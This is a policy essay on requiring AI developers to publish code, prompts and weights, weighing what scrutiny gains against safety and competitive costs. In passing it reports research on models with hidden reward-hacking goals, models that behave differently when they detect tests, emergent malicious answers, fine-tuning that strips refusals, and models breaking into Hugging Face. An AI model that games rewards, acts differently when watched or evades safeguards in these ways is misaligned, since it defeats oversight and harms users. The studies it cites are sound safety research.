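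The leak contained about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. It included roughly 40 tools the model could use, the permission checks for each one, the system prompts, a memory system and several unreleased features, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). It did not include any Claude model's weights or training data.

Readers quickly found things that users might reasonably have wanted to know:

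- The program searched users' messages for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and appeared to log that the user was frustrated. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quotes a developer, Alex Kim, who thought the company used this only to monitor the product's quality.
- The code named more than 120 other companies. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, found that some of them got favourable treatment, such as tidier display of their tools' output.
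- Notes in the code described an unreleased model's tendency to make false claims, as Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* reports.
- An "undercover mode" told the model not to mention Anthropic's internal names, or that it was an AI, when it contributed to public software projects.

Undercover mode attracted the most criticism, but it may never have been part of the product that customers used. In *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, a post on a personal blog, finisky says that Anthropic's build process removes the feature from public versions and keeps it only in those for employees. If so, the feature's code revealed something about how Anthropic's staff contributed to other people's projects, but nothing about what the tool did for customers. The case also shows that published source can differ from the program a company ships.

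Within days, a security firm reported a critical flaw in how the tool enforced users' restrictions, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026). The timing alone does not prove that the leak led to the discovery. According to heise's *Claude Code Leak*, Anthropic had thousands of copies removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, then narrowed its takedown demands to fewer than a hundred copies. By then, a developer had used OpenAI's Codex to help rewrite the core of the program in another language.

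*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) later used the code more systematically, comparing a circulated copy with ten other coding agents, including those OpenAI and Google had published voluntarily. The researchers could describe in detail how each tool managed its memory, asked for permission and isolated risky commands. Their study also suggests that much of an agent's performance depends on the model. One of the eleven programs had only about 100 lines, yet its reported scores on a standard programming test were in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the developers reported their own scores and used different models.

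Determined outsiders could have discovered much of this without the leak. Claude Code's customers already had the complete program in a compressed, hard-to-read form, with the prompts in plain text. Zechner had been tracking changes to those prompts between versions since August 2025 (*cchistory*, 2025). In July 2026 a researcher found an undisclosed tracker by inspecting an ordinary installed copy, and Anthropic called it an experiment (Malwarebytes, *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic*, 2026). A publication requirement would therefore reveal less new information about software on users' own machines than about software on the company's servers, which outsiders cannot inspect.

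### The objection that code is neither necessary nor sufficient

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, makes the best-known argument against relying on source code. The paper, written by computer scientists and lawyers who want more accountability, argues that disclosing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a system makes decisions fairly.

Outsiders often can't learn how a program behaves from its code alone, because its behaviour also depends on its inputs and on how people use it. Suppose an agency awards visas by lottery and publishes a program that draws names at random. Readers could confirm that the program as written is fair, but not whether an official had run it five times and kept the result they liked best, or had run a different program. Even when a program involves no chance, no general method can determine from its code everything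 it might do.

Publishing code is often unnecessary because an agency can prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule. Before making any decisions, it could publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule but keeps it secret, and later prove that each decision followed that rule. Kroll and colleagues add that publication can do harm, for example by helping tax cheats avoid an audit.

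Their argument is right about proof, since reading FST's code could not have proved the program fair. It is less persuasive about discovery, because reading the code revealed a data-dropping function that the lab had kept from the commission and the courts. A sealed envelope would not have helped the defendants, since the lab could have proved that it applied the function consistently to everyone. Someone outside the organisation has to examine the rule or test its effects to find out whether it is good.

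The claim that code is insufficient applies more strongly to language models. FST's programmers wrote the 97% threshold into the code, where a reader could find it. A chatbot's tendency to flatter users is in its weights, and its inference code would look the same without that tendency.

No one can yet read a model's weights and fully explain what it will do. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced the steps one of its models took to answer questions, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the company's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into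 text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on this work, but Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If a leading developer can't fully explain its own models, outsiders with the same weights won't be able to either.

### What outsiders can do with weights

Supporters of publication can reply that scientists learn a lot from things they cannot read. With the weights, researchers can change part of the model and see whether its behaviour changes, which a paid interface does not allow. They can also repeat the work years later on the same model, even if the company has withdrawn it.

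Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. All three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not. This is a direct comparison of the two kinds of access, but the sample is small and the effect of the weights cannot be separated from that of the data.

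Outside researchers have used published weights to find problems in deployed models. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which it had run on its own machines to avoid the filters on DeepSeek's service. It gave the model more than 30,000 coding prompts, some with politically sensitive details. The model's programs had security weaknesses in 19% of cases without such details, and in 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer. CrowdStrike suspected an unintended side effect of political training but could not confirm it, because DeepSeek had not published its training data.

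Weights can also help researchers find out how a fault works. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They produced this effect in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o through a paid service for customising models, so they could observe it without the weights, but explaining it required access to a model's weights. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reproduced the effect in small open-weight models, including one with only half a billion weights. After training on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine, some models gave malicious answers to up to 40% of unrelated questions. In a companion paper, the group found a pattern of internal activity associated with this behaviour. Suppressing it largely stopped the malicious answers, even in models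 trained on a different kind of bad advice.

A third line of work concerns models that behave better when they recognise a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 49 billion weights to write code in a different style whenever it detected signs of a test. When they altered its internal activity as it ran, it returned to its ordinary style, even if the prompt contained an obvious sign of a test. The habit was harmless and deliberately trained, so the method might not work on one that a model picked up by accident. But the method requires access to the model's internal activity, which an ordinary paid interface does not provide.

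These experiments needed the weights, and none needed the developer's inference code, because free programs can run most open-weight models.

### Ranking the parts by what scrutiny gains

The table ranks the seven parts of a deployed chatbot by how much publishing each one would help independent scrutiny. The ranking does not account for the downsides of publishing them, and the order is a judgement based on the cases above.

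| Rank | Part | What outsiders could find out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | What triggers a behaviour, and whether a change inside the model removes it | The DeepSeek-R1 tests and the work on malicious answers |
| 2 | Training data | Where a behaviour may have come from | The three successful audit teams had it; CrowdStrike lacked it |
| 3 | Training code, with settings and reward instructions | What the developer rewarded | X's multipliers are the nearest example |
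| 4 | Tool-using software | What the product records, permits and favours | The Claude Code leak |
| 5 | System prompt | What the developer told the model to do | Grok's published prompts, though users can often extract prompts themselves |
| 6 | Safety filters | What the developer blocks by mistake or fails to block | Outsiders can learn much of this by sending requests |
| 7 | Inference code | Faults that alter answers after training | Rare, but Anthropic had several in 2025 |

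Training code is the least certain case. No frontier developer appears to have published the full training code for its strongest model, so nobody knows how often outsiders would find a harmful reward in it.

Outsiders would learn the least from inference code, but it still has some value. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and one fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Users noticed the decline from the answers alone, while Anthropic's engineers, who had the code, took weeks to find the causes.

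## Estimating the safety cost of publication

Outsiders could learn more from a model's weights than from any other part, but the weights are also the most dangerous part to publish. Publishing a system prompt carries very different risks, so anyone drafting a publication rule has to assess each way publication could cause harm separately. Opponents often combine these risks into a single fear, that criminals or hostile governments will get hold of powerful AI.

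### Five ways publication could cause harm

The most direct safety cost is misuse by people the developer would have turned away. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, monitor for abuse and close accounts. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay defending open models, concedes that such controls measurably reduce several kinds of risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who runs the weights on a private machine avoids all these controls.

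Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. This safeguard comes with the weights, but modified copies may lose it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites a series of studies in which further training undid protections designed to withstand it. This took several hundred steps or fewer, a tiny fraction of the work of training a model.

Nobody can recall the files once they are published. This does no harm by itself, but it makes mistakes permanent. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a closed model two months after release, it can switch the model off that afternoon, but if the files are public, other people can keep running their copies.

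Publishing safety filters helps people evade them, since an attacker can practise on a private copy. This risk of misuse comes from individuals as well as organisations. Publishing training code spreads the developer's methods to rivals and hostile states, but only an organisation with a great many chips can make full use of them, so that risk comes mainly from governments and large companies.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each part of a deployed chatbot contributes to each mechanism.

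| Part | Misuse | Lost safeguards | No recall | Filter evasion | Spread of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High | High | High | Some | Some |
| Training data | Some, if it includes hazardous material | Low | High | Low | High |
| Training code | Low | Low | High | Some | High |
| Tool-using software | Some, with another model attached | Some | Some | Low | Some |
| Safety filters | Low | Low | Some | High | Some |
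| Inference code | Low | Low | Some | Low | Some |
| System prompt | Low | Low | Low | Some | Low |

A law confined to source code would therefore avoid most of the danger of misuse. Its main safety risk would be the spread of training methods, though it would also make filters easier to evade if it covered their code. The objection that publication would give terrorists an expert adviser applies to the release of weights rather than source code. Nobody has measured how much harm spreading the training methods would do, because frontier developers keep their best training code private.

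### Judging the added harm

A published model can give dangerous advice that is also in a library, so the bare fact that it gives such advice proves little. The useful quantity is marginal risk, the harm a publication adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for estimating it:

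1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

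They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, though this did not mean they were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws to be low, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let people with no skill produce pictures of a particular person, often on an ordinary laptop or phone, and such images had already harmed people.

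The February 2024 conclusion about software flaws rested on the researchers' explicit assumption that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best flaw-finding tools. A law requiring developers to publish the weights of every frontier model on the day of its release would undermine that assumption. Anyone who cites the conclusion in support of such a law has to defend it without the assumption.

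The method has other limits. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It can also hide a large total increase in risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, each increase looks minor, but the final risk is about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10). A legislature should therefore measure risk against a fixed baseline as well as a moving one.

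### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of publishing a frontier model's weights depends heavily on how soon an equally capable open model would have appeared anyway. O'Brien and colleagues, relying on research from 2024, put this lag at six to twelve months. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged about three months.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But closed models still held the top four places in Mozilla's September ranking. A drafter should assume that in late 2026 open models lag closed ones by a few months, not a year. That lag is an average, and an open model that matches a closed one on general tests may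 still be well behind in hacking or biology. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, but a rule about deployed models would not cover them.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 recognises that open-weight models bring large benefits to research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also concludes that they pose distinct problems: developers cannot recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and misuse outside monitored services is harder to prevent or trace. A shorter lag means that closed access delays these problems for less time, but it does not change the problems themselves.

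Suppose a new closed model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. Hospitals can use it from the first day, the developer's filters stop criminals from doing the same, and repairing the flaws takes five months. If an equally capable open model appears after three months, criminals have two months to attack before the repairs are finished. A law requiring the developer to publish the weights on the first day would give them five months, adding three months of danger. If the open model would have taken eight months to appear, the hospitals would have finished the repairs before then, so the law would add all five months.

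In general, the law adds the lag or the time defenders need, whichever is shorter. A lag of a few months still matters a great deal if defenders can use it, but hardly at all if their repairs take years. Real filters also let some criminals through, so the law adds less than this simple calculation suggests.

### OpenAI's test of its own open model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much damage a capable attacker could do with the model. Earlier developers had mostly tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a copy that someone has modified. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, modified the model themselves.

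The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests almost to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared the results with other models.

The modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1. It was weaker than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of danger, which for biology means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating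 a known threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models, and this conclusion contributed to the decision to release it.

This is a much better test than checking refusals, although the company that ran it wanted to release the model. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. That weakness makes the result more reassuring, because it means they probably underestimated what attackers could already do.

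However, the result applies only to gpt-oss. OpenAI had already decided to treat a stronger product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and it kept that model closed. A requirement to publish the weights of every deployed model would have covered both, even though OpenAI's tests justified releasing gpt-oss but were a reason not to release ChatGPT Agent's weights.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

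If an attacker can train refusals out of a model, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. To test this idea, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a collection without documents related to biological threats.

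Their filter first searched for suspicious terms. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main collection. In the milder version, a small model also checked part of the flagged text and restored harmless documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models scored poorly on questions about dangerous biology, even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant to such training as the best earlier safeguards. But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might do, the models could use it. No defence they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

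The models were small, and the researchers tested harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so the same protection may not hold in a frontier model. Removing only part of the data may also achieve little. OpenAI had cut several sets of biological data for gpt-oss roughly in half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a comparable model without those cuts.

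Filtering hazardous text out of the training data is still the most promising safeguard for published weights. Developers must do this before they train a model, so a law that applied to existing models would come too late for their developers to filter the data. If the law also covers training data, it should exempt the documents a safety filter removed, because together they would be a ready-made collection of hazardous text.

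### What attackers did in late 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, described how criminals had been using AI in attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). The attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks are programs that let a model carry out an attack step by step, and their makers designed them for testing an organisation's defences.

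The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools let them attack quickly, persistently and cheaply. The tools were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

Supporters of open models can point out that the attackers did nothing new and that some of them used closed models through illegal resellers, so keeping weights secret had not kept those models from criminals. Opponents can reply that making attacks cheaper is itself a marginal harm, because an attacker who can try many more targets is more dangerous even if only the poorly defended ones are breached. The opponents are right about this, though the NCSC did not separate the effect of open models from that of the frameworks or the resellers. Its findings also apply to the tool-using software in the table above, because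 a published framework is useful to an attacker whichever model it runs.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that month that AI was also helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, the free operating system behind much of the internet, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. This is compatible with the rise in AI-assisted attacks, which mostly used old weaknesses that organisations had left open.

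The best models were still improving. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the UK's AI Security Institute had built, one with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The November findings are good evidence about the open models criminals already had, but poor evidence about what criminals would do with the weights of the strongest models, which a broad publication requirement would give them.

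### The cryptography that two developers would not explain

A few days later, the two leading American developers announced discoveries that they considered too dangerous to publish. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the companies said that they were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

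OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended, and are urging everyone else to hurry too.

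This is the clearest recent example of secrecy giving defenders time. Replacing cryptography takes months or years, while an attacker with a working method could start at once. A publication requirement would not have forced the companies to reveal the method, because the models were unreleased and a research finding is not part of a deployed model. But if a company later released one of those models and had to publish its weights, other people might be able to use it without filters to find the same weaknesses.

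The case also shows that such a secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they warn in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The case does not count against openness in general, because cryptographers normally publish their algorithms so that others can try to break them, and the companies could test these systems because the designs were public. The best policy here was to publish the designs, warn people about the flaws and keep the method of attack secret until users had time to move.

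### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

The release of Kimi K3 in July made the safety of open weights a political dispute in Washington. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of a stronger Anthropic model, a technique called distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes both statements.

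Technology companies replied with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) interprets it as an attempt to prevent government restrictions in the name of safety. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI, which keep their own best models closed. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

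The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody controls the copies and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find and fix more problems than a few companies will. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

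Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

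Anthropic makes its money from closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, just as many of the signatories have an interest in free models to build on. The two sides disagree less about the facts than their quarrel suggested. Both accept that copies can't be controlled and that a blanket ban would be a mistake. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more, which probably depends on the threat.

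### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

In computer security, defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own systems before anyone attacks and permanently repair the flaws they find. Published weights help them further, because a hospital or a bank can check confidential software without sending it to an AI company and without its security work being mistaken for an attack by a filter.

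Most legitimate defenders can already pay to use a closed model, while the developer tries to keep criminals out. Publishing the weights therefore improves attackers' access more than defenders'. David Chismon, a technical chief at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* similarly warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, though they can still do much with it. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent could shut down the network it was supposed to protect.

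Some of the best defences against bioweapons lie outside the model. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed a letter urging Congress to require screening of sales of synthetic materials that could be used in a bioweapon (Fortune, 2026). Screening would help whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. It is an example of the fifth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, and a legislature that wanted weights published would be wise to put such defences in place first.

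### When secrecy fails

Supporters of publication can also argue that secrecy doesn't last. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model and the code of Claude Code both leaked. If secrets like these will leak anyway, requiring developers to publish them adds little risk and at least gives everyone the same access.

Distillation strengthens this argument, because the copier needs neither the weights nor the code. Amodei acknowledges that distillation can bring Chinese developers "within a few months" of the American frontier, though not level with it. If so, secrecy gives a developer a few months' lead, and the spread of methods from published training code might do less harm than opponents fear.

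Theft and distillation are good reasons to doubt that secrecy will stop a determined government, but they do not show that publishing weights would add nothing to ordinary crime. An intelligence service that steals a model has a reason to guard it, while anyone can download a published model. Amodei says that whether a model is open is irrelevant to his main fear, which is an authoritarian government using AI for military power or repression. The most dangerous model might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to an army.

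Closed developers also cause accidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though the company controlled the weights, the filters and the test environment. The letter's signatories are right that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". But publishing those models' weights would not have prevented the break-in, and it would have let less careful people run the same models without monitoring. Such accidents strengthen the case for outside testing and compulsory incident reports more than the case for publishing weights.

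### Permission to publish and a duty to publish

Most defenders of open models want developers to be free to publish, not required to. The July letter asks the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that transparency usually makes models safer and ask for more support for American open models, but not for mandatory publication. AI Frontiers wants powerful open models "permitted by default" but rejects an absolute commitment to opening everything. It would accept requiring frontier developers to get independent evaluations before release.

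The proposal closest to an obligation comes from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, suggests that companies using this protection should have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation. A company could decline the protection, and it would not have to publish a model that failed the evaluation.

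The safety record of open models therefore does not by itself show that a general duty to publish would be safe. That record comes largely from models whose developers chose to release them, often because they were weaker than the best closed models or because tests had gone well. OpenAI published gpt-oss after its worst-case study and released the stronger GPT-5, with closed weights, two days later. Inferring from such cases that every model is safe to publish would be like judging the safety of all drugs by those that companies chose to sell without a prescription.

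A duty to publish would also conflict with other government policy. Lambert and Xu note that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Nobody could enforce such an export restriction on weights that anyone can download.

The gap matters much less for other parts of the system. Requiring developers to publish system prompts would add very little danger, and supporters can defend that requirement without settling the argument over open weights. For training code, they would have to show that the benefit of outside scrutiny outweighs the help that publication gives to rivals.

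If a duty to publish weights exempted the most dangerous models, or at least delayed their release, a developer that wanted to keep its weights secret, perhaps to protect its income, would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. When publication is voluntary, a developer that wants to publish has a reason to play down what its model can do. Under either system, someone other than the developer should carry out the tests that decide whether the weights become public.

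## Estimating the effect on competition and investment

A developer that publishes its weights or training code also gives competitors something it paid for. Supporters of a publication requirement see this as an advantage. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and those few set its price and decide who may use it and when to withdraw it. If anyone could run the model, other companies would sell access to it more cheaply, and start-ups could build on it without depending on a supplier that might become a competitor.

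Opponents reply that no company would keep spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models it had to give away. They also warn that foreign rivals would copy American developers' work without publishing their own. A country can bind only the companies that do business there, so a rival that did no business in the United States could keep its methods secret.

Supporters mostly describe how a publication rule would affect existing models, while opponents mostly describe how it would affect models that nobody has trained yet. The rule could therefore lower prices in its first year but lead to fewer new models by its fifth.

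Revenue figures support the complaint about concentration. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue Despite Growing User* (2026) reports the research firm Rhodium Group's estimates of annual revenue, based on each company's latest monthly figure. The estimates are about $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, and about $10.5 billion for six leading Chinese developers combined. The two American companies thus had 91% of the total, but the comparison leaves out Google and so overstates their share of the market.

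But buyers already have cheaper choices. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September scored three points below the leading closed one on a general index and cost 60% as much. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), a Chinese account of Rhodium's work, reports a wider price gap, with a standard task costing 4 to 50 cents on most leading Chinese models and two to four dollars on the strongest Claude model. Since open models trail closed ones by about four months, a duty to publish weights would mostly give ordinary buyers a comparable open model a few months sooner. The benefit would be larger if open developers fell behind or stopped publishing.

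### A formal model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out how a developer would respond to rules on openness. In the game, a developer has already trained a general-purpose model, and a specialist company can adapt it to a particular field. Before they act, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty for a developer whose model falls short. The penalty could be a fine, but under the EU's AI Act it would be the cost of the paperwork from which open models are exempt.

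The game has three steps:

1. The developer and the specialist agree on how to split the revenue. δ is the developer's share if the model is closed.
2. The developer chooses an openness level, ω, between 0 and 1. At 0 it does not release the model at all, just above 0 it sells a fully closed product, and at 1 it publishes everything with no restrictions on use.
3. The specialist improves the model's performance from α₀ to α₁.

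Revenue equals final performance, α₁. The payoffs are:

Developer: (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p

Specialist: (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cωα₁

Here ε is the developer's reputational gain from openness, *c* is the cost of running the model relative to revenue, and *p* is the penalty, which the developer pays only if ω is below the regulator's threshold. As the developer opens the model, it loses sales income but gains reputation. It spends more on documenting the release and managing its risks (the α₀ω term), and it passes the running costs to the specialist. Openness also makes the specialist's improvements cheaper, because the formula divides their cost by ω. The specialist does best by raising performance to α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

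The following example, which is not in the paper, puts assumed values into the formulas: a starting performance of 1, a running-cost ratio of 0.1 and a reputational gain of 0.5. If the developer opens the model completely, the specialist raises performance to 1 + (1 − 0.1)/2 = 1.45. The developer's payoff is then 0.5 × 1.45 − 1 = −0.275, and the specialist's is about 1.10. If the developer withholds the model, both payoffs are zero, so it withholds. Releasing the model would benefit the developer only if the reputational gain exceeded 1 ÷ 1.45, or about 0.69.

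If no rule applied and the two companies split the revenue equally, the developer would sell a closed model for a payoff of 0.4, and the specialist would get 0.5. A law requiring full openness would therefore leave both worse off than no law. A penalty would not bring about full openness either, because the developer would pay up to 0.4 to stay closed and would leave the market if the penalty were higher. A modest threshold would work better. If the regulator set it at 0.25 with a penalty of 0.25, and the revenue split stayed the same, the developer would comply. Its payoff would fall to about 0.21 and the specialist's would rise to about 0.62.

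These results depend heavily on the assumed cost of releasing a model. In the formula, full release costs the developer α₀, as much as the unimproved model could earn in total. Careful documentation and safety work probably cost less than that. The table shows the developer's payoff from full openness at the paper's release cost and at a tenth of it.

| Reputational gain (ε) | Release cost of 1, as in the formula | Release cost of 0.1 |
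|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.855 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | −0.275 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 0.015 | 0.915 |

With the lower cost and a gain of 0.5 from openness, the developer would publish everything without any law, because it would get 0.625, compared with 0.4 from a closed model. Frontier developers don't publish everything, which suggests that they expect to gain much less than 0.5 or that publication has costs the formula omits. With a gain of 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues often use, the developer would obey a duty to publish but would lose most of its income.

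The game's largest omission is the cost of training, which the developer has already paid when the game begins. If training cost 0.3 on the same scale, a closed model's payoff of 0.4 would cover it, but an open model's payoff of 0.045 would not. The developer would still publish the model it had, because a small payoff is better than none, but it would have no reason to train the next one. This lost incentive is the opponents' main argument. The game also has only one developer, so it cannot show whether rivals would cut prices or whether foreign companies would copy.

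Qiu and colleagues study exemptions and penalties that a developer can choose to bear, not an absolute duty. They find that a rule's effect depends on how good the model already is. In one example, where a weak model has a starting performance of 0.1, a threshold of 0.6 with a small penalty raises the developer's payoff from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109. Both gain because the model would not sell without the specialist's work. A strong model, the kind a publication requirement for frontier developers would cover, sells without that help, so a rule can at most move income from the developer to the specialist.

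### What happens to a developer's income

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, provided something close to an experiment in August 2026. It published the weights of its model GLM 5.3 Flash on the day it began selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to many companies' models. According to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a summary of Epoch AI research, other companies were selling access to the model within hours. Twelve were doing so after a day and 26 by 15 September, and eight of the 26 charged less than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's daily traffic fell by 70%.

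Supporters and opponents can both cite this case. Competition arrived almost at once, some sellers charged less and people used the model more, although an introductory discount may have affected the early figures. But the developer lost most of the business to companies that had not paid for the training. Similarly, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models. The reputational gain in Qiu and colleagues' formula also includes fame, recruits and investment, but these would have to be worth a great deal to bring the total near 69%.

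Developers that publish weights have found several other ways to earn money:

- **Selling access anyway.** A developer can run its own model more efficiently than others do. Epoch AI put DeepSeek's gross margin on this business, before the cost of research, at 70% to 80%. Z.ai's was about 25% in the first half of 2026.
- **Installing models for large customers.** Governments and banks pay for help in running a model on their own machines. This produced 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, but the company has since cut it back because every customer needs so much separate work.
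- **Earning from another business.** Alibaba and ByteDance can use AI to sell cloud computing and advertising, which a company that only makes models cannot do.
- **Charging for large-scale use.** Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to AI models, and whose annual revenue exceeds $20 million, to sign a separate commercial agreement.

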